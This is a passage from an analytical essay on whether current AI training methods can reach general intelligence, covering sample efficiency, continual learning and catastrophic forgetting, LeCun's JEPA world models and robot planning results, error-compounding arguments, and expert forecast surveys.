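Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a founder of Safe Superintelligence, stressed the second gap in a November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but does less well in later work than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

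Patel connects the two gaps in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. One job produces little data, so a learner that needs a lot of data cannot learn much from it. Companies avoid the problem by having models practise before release, but this requires tasks that are not only checkable but also "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt them from the same starting point. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to master ordinary websites than programming. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. He acknowledges other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

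Developers can build copies of websites for models to practise on, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times, so these don't meet Karpathy's conditions for practice either. The companies hope that models will transfer general skills from the tasks they can practise to those they can't. Patel doubts this, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and in O'Neill's experience, training on tasks of one length helps with longer ones.

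### How much data people and models need

Patel also writes that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. He gave the basis for this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour meets about 200 million by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio depends heavily on which training figure one uses:

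| Training tokens | Times the human figure |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 165,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

"One-millionth" is therefore near the extreme end of a rough estimate, and elsewhere in the June essay Patel writes "thousands to millions". The human figure is more reliable. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College, calculates that a child would hear about 105 million words by the age of four, using the deliberately excessive assumption of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

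The meaning of the ratio is less clear, because people learn from much more than words. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum essay, attributes much of the gap to unfair comparisons between experienced people and networks that start from random weights. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. People took under two minutes to finish the normal game but more than 20 to finish the disguised version, because they could no longer recognise ladders, keys and enemies. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours already has many years of practice at seeing and moving.

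Patel replies that sensory experience adds up to perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still hundreds of times less than DeepSeek's 33 trillion. He adds that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The forum essay gives a far higher estimate for sensory data, at least as large as a leading model's training data, and there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. Evolution is also an incomplete explanation. The human genome has about three billion letters, too few to store anything like a trained network's weights, although it could specify good learning rules and drives.

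Brain size may account for part of the difference. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted this relationship with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The published exponents are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. If a developer divides computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term makes up about 45 percent of the avoidable loss. An infinitely large model would remove that term and could reach the original loss with about 12 percent of the data. Patel gives a similar figure, a tenfold reduction in data, and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands or more. However, the formula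 comes from ordinary-sized models and measures loss on text, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly a brain-sized network would learn a new skill.

Patel more usefully compares educated people with pretrained models. A programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but Patel says companies still hire hundreds of experts to produce training examples for each new skill. The model's lack of a childhood can't explain this, because it has already been trained on more text than any person has read. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, made a similar point in the comments on the forum essay. He said no known algorithm can spend 18 years' worth of time in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's writer conceded that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing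 agent could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving.

That agent, EfficientZero V2, exceeded the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It did so by practising many imagined moves for each real one, and Byrnes thinks the imagined moves should count as practice too. Models can also learn more from each example during pretraining. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model wrote new documents based on pairs of related documents in its training data. Adding these to pretraining gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Both methods still use gradient descent, and both use more computing power to learn from less data.

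The gap is much smaller within a session. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once, as the forum essay points out. Poor sample efficiency is therefore mainly a problem with learning that changes the weights, and lasting learning has so far required changing them.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A model with two weights shows the difficulty. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. For an old input, (1, 0), it correctly predicts 1. For a new input, (1, 1), the right answer is 4, but it predicts 2. Both weights affect the new answer equally, so gradient descent raises both to 2. The new answer is now right, but the model predicts 2 for the old input instead of 1. Weights of 1 and 3 would have given both right answers, but gradient descent did not find them because the loss contained only the new example.

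Training a model on new data can make it lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent much of this by mixing old examples with new ones, but that takes more computation and requires access to the old data. The code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model from its users' actions. Patel says the model handles over 400 million requests a day, all for the same kind of prediction. Javed told Sequoia Capital that one person's stream of data would be far too narrow for such updates, and that training on it would destroy earlier knowledge.

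Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His first remedy is for the system to learn a separate step size for each weight. In the example above, a step size near zero for w₁ would keep it at 1 and let w₂ rise to 3. Most weights in a large network would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only a few weights. Javed said developers could not add this to an existing model, because the network has to learn the step sizes along with everything else from the start. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will deter the large companies. The cure is still a prediction, as he and Sutton gave no results for a large language model.

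Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training an image-recognition network on a series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart a new pair of object types from the ImageNet collection. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no useful hidden layers. Forgetting could not explain the drop, because each test covered only the current task. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, and the others became less varied.

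Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps gradient descent but regularly replaces a tiny share of the least useful units with new random ones. The new units do no immediate damage because they start with no influence on the output. With this method, the network kept its ability to learn. The experiments used small networks that started from random weights. They point to a risk in training indefinitely, but do not measure how much plasticity today's language models have lost.

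### Long contexts and written notes

A developer can avoid both problems by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model a longer memory. The model keeps a record of its work in its context or writes notes for later sessions. This uses no gradient descent after release, so the model doesn't lose its existing abilities.

Memory is the main limit. Patel calculates that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its weights hold only 0.075 bits for each of them, about 35 million times less than a token in the context takes up. Patel thinks this compression is useful for more than saving memory, because it forces a learner to keep general lessons and discard details.

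Notes take up far less room, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and leave notes for the next. The analogy suits physical skills better than office work, where written procedures already help new employees.

### Copying a session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation is meant to turn what a model learned from its context into lasting knowledge. It works like DeepSeek's merging of specialists, except that the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. Both receive the request, but only the teacher receives extra information, such as a worked example. Gradient descent then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the method requires no external reward.

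In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about natural disasters that happened after its training. They expanded 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles into questions and answers about five times as long. The self-distilled model got every detail right in 89 percent of its answers, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 9 percent after training on the articles alone. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, it scored 98 percent and the fine-tuned model 80 percent.

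When Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train one model on science, tool use and medicine in turn, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill soon after training on the next one began. Self-distillation also did better when the model had up to 128 attempts at a question, so the training had done more than make its existing answers reliable. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computing power as fine-tuning, and the model still lost some old abilities. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning because the teacher could not make good use of the examples. The student also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

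Patel hopes companies will use this method to learn from real work. He had complained that rewards carry little information, as Ord did in his paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But Patel now values the small updates that result for preserving old abilities, and he expects self-distillation to do the same.

Later experiments cast doubt on this. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes versions of the method by the information the teacher receives. The teacher receives examples in Shenfeld and colleagues' version, and feedback such as error messages in another version, called SDPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reported a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, the reward method described earlier. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then tested SDPO over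 a longer sequence of mathematics, science, tool use and coding. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56 percent in mathematics and GRPO scored 45 percent. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34 percent and its tool-use score to 10 percent, well below where the model had started. A version whose teacher changed faster fell to nearly zero after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its starting score in every category.

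Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to correcting the student at every token, which passes on the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its knowledge. These errors can grow when the student's weights also feed back into the teacher. Updating the teacher only occasionally repaired much of the damage in a single subject.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, an October study from Microsoft Research, show how much depends on the teacher. They trained five Qwen models on 50,000 mathematics problems and then tested them on mathematics and on seven other tests. These are the changes for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, in percentage points:

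| Training method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Reward for correct answers | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned model | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from the reward-trained model | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Self-distillation with the solution shown to the teacher | −3.0 | −0.1 |

The last version forgot almost nothing but also failed to learn. Across the five models, students of reward-trained teachers kept their old abilities better than students of fine-tuned teachers, although both were trained on their own answers. These models are small and went through only one or a few rounds of training, whereas a system that kept learning after deployment would need thousands of rounds.

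### Changing the weights during use

In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model predict each token of the user's text and apply gradient descent to its errors:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and measures its prediction loss.
2. Gradient descent updates one set of layers in the last quarter of the network.
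3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore causes 128 updates. A second set of layers stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The model has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens, so any information about earlier ones has to come from the changed weights.

Doing this with an ordinary model barely helped in a small test. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulated the updates during pretraining and used an outer loop of gradient descent to find starting weights that these updates would improve. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model gained as much from longer texts as one that could look back at every token, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster. However, it starts each text from the same weights, so the method improves its memory within one document but does not let it accumulate experience over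 months. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also stores the prompt in temporary weights, but avoids computing full gradients through every adapted layer because that would take too much computation.

Google's nested learning aims to give language models longer memory. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. In their account, a standard model has only two speeds of learning. Its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, respond to every token, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training. Their system, Hope, has several groups of memory layers that update at different rates. The fast groups adapt quickly but soon forget, and the model can partly recover what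 they lose from the slow groups, which keep knowledge for longer. Another component learns its own update rule.

Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning a new language, adding new categories and answering questions about new documents. Their system still relies on gradients, and they describe it as a set of nested optimisation problems. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) adapted the self-modifying part, which can change its own learning rule, to images. It found that unrestricted updates made this part unstable, so it limits the step size.

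Most of these remedies optimise parameters in a different way or at a different time. If one of them succeeds, it will have filled the gap in continual learning through parameter optimisation, the method that is insufficient according to the argument.

### More experience as the cure

Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience" paper proposes a larger change, in which agents would act and learn in a single stream of experience lasting years. Present agents mostly work in short episodes and carry little from one to the next. With a longer stream, a health assistant could find out over months which advice improves someone's sleep. Silver and Sutton expect such experience eventually to teach agents far more than human data can.

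Sutton's OaK architecture, which he presented in 2025, goes into more detail about how such an agent might learn. The name stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a way of acting that continues until some result. The agent repeats five steps for as long as it runs:

1. It constructs new features, which are concepts for describing its situation.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about a feature that looks useful.
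3. It learns an option that achieves this.
4. It learns to predict what the option will lead to.
5. It uses those predictions to plan for more reward.

Learned step sizes are supposed to protect old knowledge throughout. OaK depends on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which does not yet exist at the scale of language models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps.

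He and Javed reject artificial training data as a way around the problem. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every learner must rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to its surroundings. When the interviewer objected that self-driving cars had trained successfully in simulators, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand. Patel's concern about scarce data also applies to this programme. An agent that learns from a single stream of real experience cannot repeat the same month a thousand times, so it would need the sample efficiency that current training lacks.

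Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is testing a version of this view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, his goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that works out the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and that Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, will lead reinforcement learning there. Investors' confidence is weak evidence about the science. A better test would be whether the company's agents learn broad skills outside games, without human text and from a practical amount of experience.

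### Whether the weights need to change

Some people expect better in-context learning to make all this unnecessary. Patel, who disagrees, summarises their case. Training is a one-time cost that a company spreads over billions of sessions, so its inefficiency may not matter. Models already learn quickly within a session, and they are improving. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model might become useful with six months of work in its context. A commenter on his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added that thousands of copies could gather data, identify the skills they lacked and build tasks to train those skills. The copies might learn faster than a person even if they needed 1,000 times as much data. This would not work for something like winning a war, which they could not attempt 1,000 times.

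Patel replied in 2026 that a context cannot grow forever and that what a model learns in it is lost unless it is stored in the weights. He had also argued in the December essay that companies' behaviour counts against the optimists, since training models in advance to use programs such as Excel would be pointless if they were about to learn on the job. The inference is weak, because teaching a common skill once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it, as he partly concedes. He expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years, but thought its effects could be explosive because copies of a model could merge what they had each learned.

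A direct test would place two copies of a model in the same unfamiliar job for several months, with equal computing power. The job would have to be unlike the model's training tasks and require judgement as well as facts. Both copies would use their context and notes, but only one would update its weights. If the copy with fixed weights kept improving and matched the other on new tasks, weight updates would be unnecessary for that job. If it levelled off while the other kept improving without losing old skills, that would be good evidence for Sutton and Patel's view.

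Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment on natural disasters includes a small version of this comparison. A model with unchanged weights, given the right article for each question by a perfect search tool, got every detail right 91 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the self-distilled model. It is easier to answer factual questions from a text than to practise a skill from one, so the result favours a long context only for knowledge that someone has written down and the model can find.

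## World models and planning as a missing component

Sutton's OaK agent would eventually learn a model of the world and plan with it. LeCun considers this the main ability current systems lack. With a world model, a system can predict the results of different actions and compare them before acting, even in a new situation.

LeCun presented the idea in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He asked how machines could learn mostly by observation, plan in ways that fit gradient-based learning, and represent the world at several levels of detail. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company trying to build such systems.

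### Too little data and the wrong target

LeCun thinks text is too thin a record of the world. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, estimated how much a child sees by the age of four. The child is awake for about 16,000 hours, and 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, gets about one-fiftieth as much data as a child gets from watching the world. At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

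Newer models have narrowed this gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which reduces the ratio to about 17, and 200 trillion would reduce it to about 3. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can use, because each moment of vision closely resembles the last, and LeCun's own method discards much of the visual detail. Patel's point that blind people are just as intelligent as sighted people counts against this argument too.

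LeCun also argues that networks should not try to predict every detail of sensory data. A language model can give a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but no network could do the same for the roughly 10^473,000 possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Much of the detail, such as the position of every blade of grass, is also unpredictable. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun compares the problem to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. He wants a network to find a similarly simplified description of the world and make its predictions within it.

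This objection applies mainly to video. LeCun told Manyika that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language, and that he was surprised how well it worked for text. Some of his earlier doubts about language models are also out of date. His 2024 slides say language models are bad at mathematics and at using tools such as calculators, but DeepSeek's later models do both well.

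LeCun's doubts about planning are harder to dismiss. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, whereas a planner searches for the answer that scores best. Some systems built on language models produce many candidate answers and pick the best. He accepts that this is search but calls it "very primitive", because it compares strings of tokens instead of abstract representations of the problem.

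### Whether errors compound

LeCun's most quoted argument says that language models must fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, this is 37 percent for n = 100 and 0.004 percent for n = 1,000. LeCun concludes in his slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

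The arithmetic is right, but its relevance depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists:

1. The probability of an error is the same at every position.
2. Errors are independent of one another.
3. Nothing written later can repair an error.

LeCun has acknowledged the second one. PPC Land quotes a slide from his New York University seminar that gives the formula with the words "assuming independence of errors".

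Dropping the third assumption changes the result. Suppose a model has a 0.01 chance of going wrong at each token and, once off track, a 0.1 chance of recovering at each token. As the output grows, the probability that the model is on track levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. Miranda proposes testing whether this kind of recovery model fits real systems with an automatic checker better than LeCun's formula does, but reports no results. Recovery also helps only when the end result is what matters. A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before it answers, but it cannot correct a wrong figure in an email it has already sent.

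Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption. They cite evidence that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and treat these as the decisions where a serious error can happen. If 90 out of 1,000 tokens are critical, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct 40 percent of the time. But if critical tokens remain 9 percent of the text, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, to 0.01 percent at 10,000 tokens. Their argument therefore also requires the number of critical decisions to grow more slowly than the text, which they hypothesise but have not measured. The kind of text probably matters too. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives exponential decay where every part depends on every other, as in a poem, but not where dependencies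 are local, as it assumes they are in code.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumptions directly. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task required only looking up each word's number and adding it, with no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, even the best model in the main experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was nearly perfect on the first turn but had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

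The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was much higher after a history without errors than after one with many, so earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Errors are therefore not independent, but in this case the dependence makes results worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in one turn without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, completed over 100 and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Both DeepSeek models write one token at a time, so the improvement did not require the redesign LeCun had in mind. Even under his own assumptions, a system with error rate e per step succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps. That length rises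 from 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step to 693 at 99.9 percent.

A running total is a very artificial task, so evidence from practical work is also useful. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute that a software task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. METR's researchers also noticed that newer agents adapted to their mistakes more often, while older ones had repeated the failed action.

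Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same pattern. If half of the tasks carry a 50 percent risk of failure per hour and half carry 5 percent, the overall failure rate is 27.5 percent in the first hour but 20.5 percent in the second, because many of the hard tasks have already failed. Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence, and Zhao's analysis of five leading models in an older METR release suggests that the risk rises during a task, unless human working time is just a loose measure of difficulty. Long tasks remain a weakness, but none of this evidence supports the claim that writing one token at a time imposes a fixed limit.

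### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder, which turns an input such as a video clip into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which works only with representations. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest version that LeCun helped to build at Meta. Its first stage of training works as follows:

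1. The training program hides parts of a video clip.
2. The encoder turns the visible parts into a representation.
3. The predictor estimates the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A second encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the right answer.
5. Gradient descent changes the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predictor's numbers and the second encoder's. If the predictor gives (3, 5) and the second encoder gives (4, 3), the loss is 1 + 2 = 3. The network does not have to generate the missing pixels, so the encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict.

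This freedom can lead to what researchers call collapse. If both encoders gave (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making the second encoder's weights a slowly moving average of the first's. Gradient descent cannot adjust the second encoder directly, so it cannot simply move the answers towards the predictions. LeCun says in his slides that researchers don't completely understand why methods of this type work. He also describes another remedy, which adds terms to the loss that penalise representations whose numbers hardly vary between inputs or duplicate one another.

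To plan, the system also needs to know what its own actions do. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues stopped changing the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. This predictor takes the current representation and a movement of the arm, and estimates the next representation. Someone then gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and a planning program chooses each movement by search:

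1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The program draws several hundred random movements.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
4. The program keeps the movements whose results come closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new image and starts again.

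The weights stay fixed during this search, and only the proposed movements change. Training the weights therefore does not provide this kind of planning by itself, although the planning is useless without a trained world model.

LeCun's full design stacks several such models. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport, the next plans to find a taxi, and a lower one plans how to get down to the street. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, make this hierarchical JEPA the main building block of the proposal. LeCun would also give the planner fixed "guardrail" costs so that it avoids plans with unsafe predicted results, though these costs could prevent only the harms that the world model predicts.

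### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The robot stage used less than 62 hours of recordings, with no rewards and no labels saying which attempts had succeeded. Assran and colleagues then tried the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory:

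| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

Octo had already trained on over a million recorded robot attempts, so the comparison is good evidence that training on video can reduce the need for robot data. The exact success rates are less certain, because the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing each object than at grasping it alone. This suggests that the set-ups differed in difficulty or that 20 trials were too few.

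Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's claim about pixels. They adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to plan for the same arm. It never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 50 percent with the box in that laboratory. Cosmos also took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though its planner evaluated a tenth as many candidates. This is a clear practical advantage for predicting representations. However, Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and a video model designed for planning might do better.

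The system planned only a very short way ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The system switched between these goals after a fixed number of steps, so people had already done the higher-level planning that LeCun wants a hierarchy to do. At 16 seconds each, the 18 steps would take nearly five minutes. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

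Assran and colleagues also list error accumulation among the system's limits, because its predictions get worse when it feeds them back into itself to look further ahead. Errors therefore compound in JEPAs as well as in language models, and the remedies are similar. They trained the predictor on two-step predictions, and the robot takes a new picture after every movement, much as a coding agent reads the computer's response after every command.

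The survey *World Models* (2026) presents V-JEPA 2 as the version that extended the JEPA approach from understanding video to robot planning. AMI Labs wants to go much further. Observer reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and aims to build systems for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. When LeCun presented these plans in June, he said "It's not going to happen next year". The published robot results are still far from LeCun's own standard, which is a ten-year-old's ability to clear a dinner table after being shown once.

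### Whether prediction already produces world models

If training on prediction already gives networks a world model, the component LeCun considers missing may be partly present. The best-known early evidence that it does comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on lists of moves. It was never given the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity, and its predictions were usually right.

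A probe can find information that a network does not use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity so that it represented a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the new board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if it labelled discs as "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white.

These studies refute the claim that predicting the next token can never produce an internal model of the thing that generates the tokens. They don't show how good such models are outside games. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and a computer can generate millions of games, whereas text about the physical world is incomplete and often wrong.

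In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. Newton explained such paths with a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. To find out whether the network had learned anything equivalent, the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should need few examples to predict forces correctly. But when they used a program to find the formula that best described this network's force predictions, the formula made no physical sense.

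The finding fits LeCun's view that accurate prediction is not enough. He told Manyika that astronomers predicted planets' positions well for centuries before they found the simple description, in which the Earth orbits the Sun like the other planets. The finding also matters in practice, because models that did better on Vafa and colleagues' test were better at learning new tasks that relied on the same underlying rules.

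However, the test measures whether a network favours one particular theory. A person can catch a ball without knowing Newton's law, and a network could have a useful model that researchers don't recognise. This network was also trained only on orbits, while a leading language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can write a program that applies the law. The result doesn't favour JEPA either, since JEPA would have to pass the same test. For LeCun's purposes, a better experiment would change something in an unfamiliar environment and test whether a system could predict the effects of its actions and use those predictions to plan.

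### Adding world models to present systems

LeCun's own systems also learn by parameter optimisation. V-JEPA 2's first stage took 252,000 steps of gradient descent on a loss, and his 2022 proposal uses fully differentiable modules so that gradients can pass through them. He disputes what the network should predict and what data it should learn from. In his 2024 slides, he also recommends replacing reinforcement learning with planning, and using reinforcement learning only when a plan's outcome differs from the system's prediction. His work therefore supports the argument's second step only if "this optimisation" means training on tokens and rewards, not gradient descent in general.

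This makes it easier for the large laboratories to adopt his ideas. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, treats world models and reinforcement learning as separate approaches that a developer can combine. It reports that world models already help train self-driving cars, and that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large generative models that simulate the world.

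Assran and colleagues took a step in this direction by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model. The combined system, with 8 billion parameters, set records for models of its size on several tests of answering questions about video, and scored 84 percent on one called PerceptionTest. They suggest connecting a language model to the robot in a similar way, so that people could give it goals in words instead of pictures. A language model might also supply the intermediate goals that people had to provide in the pick-and-place tests.

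LeCun could reply that simulators which generate every pixel repeat the mistake he objects to, and that attaching a video encoder to a language model does not enable the model to plan. The Cosmos comparison gives the first reply some support. But both replies are about which design works best, and a laboratory that already has the computing power, video and engineers could switch designs. If AMI Labs shows that planning with learned representations works over long periods, its larger rivals could copy the method, so the absence of this component today is weak evidence that general intelligence is far off.

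## Expert forecasts and benchmark results

Many AI researchers doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence. In a survey for AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the figure that critics quote most often.

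Of the survey's 475 participants, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 53 percent were in North America, according to The Decoder. Academics have less commercial interest in the answer than company researchers do, but they see fewer unpublished results. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that learn to reason from rewards were still new.

The question's wording is a bigger problem, because "scaling up" could mean only training larger networks, or it could include better rewards, longer memory and tools. The question also gives no date. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 after one new idea and someone who expects it in 2100 could both answer "unlikely". The result therefore supports the claim that something is missing, but not that general intelligence is far off.

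In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When asked instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

AI Impacts defines the first milestone as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when they can do the same for every occupation. Machines that could do every task could do every job, so the second milestone should not come later than the first. Respondents put it 69 years later, which shows how much the answers depend on wording. The answers also change quickly. Since the previous year's survey, the forecast date had moved 13 years earlier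 for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations.

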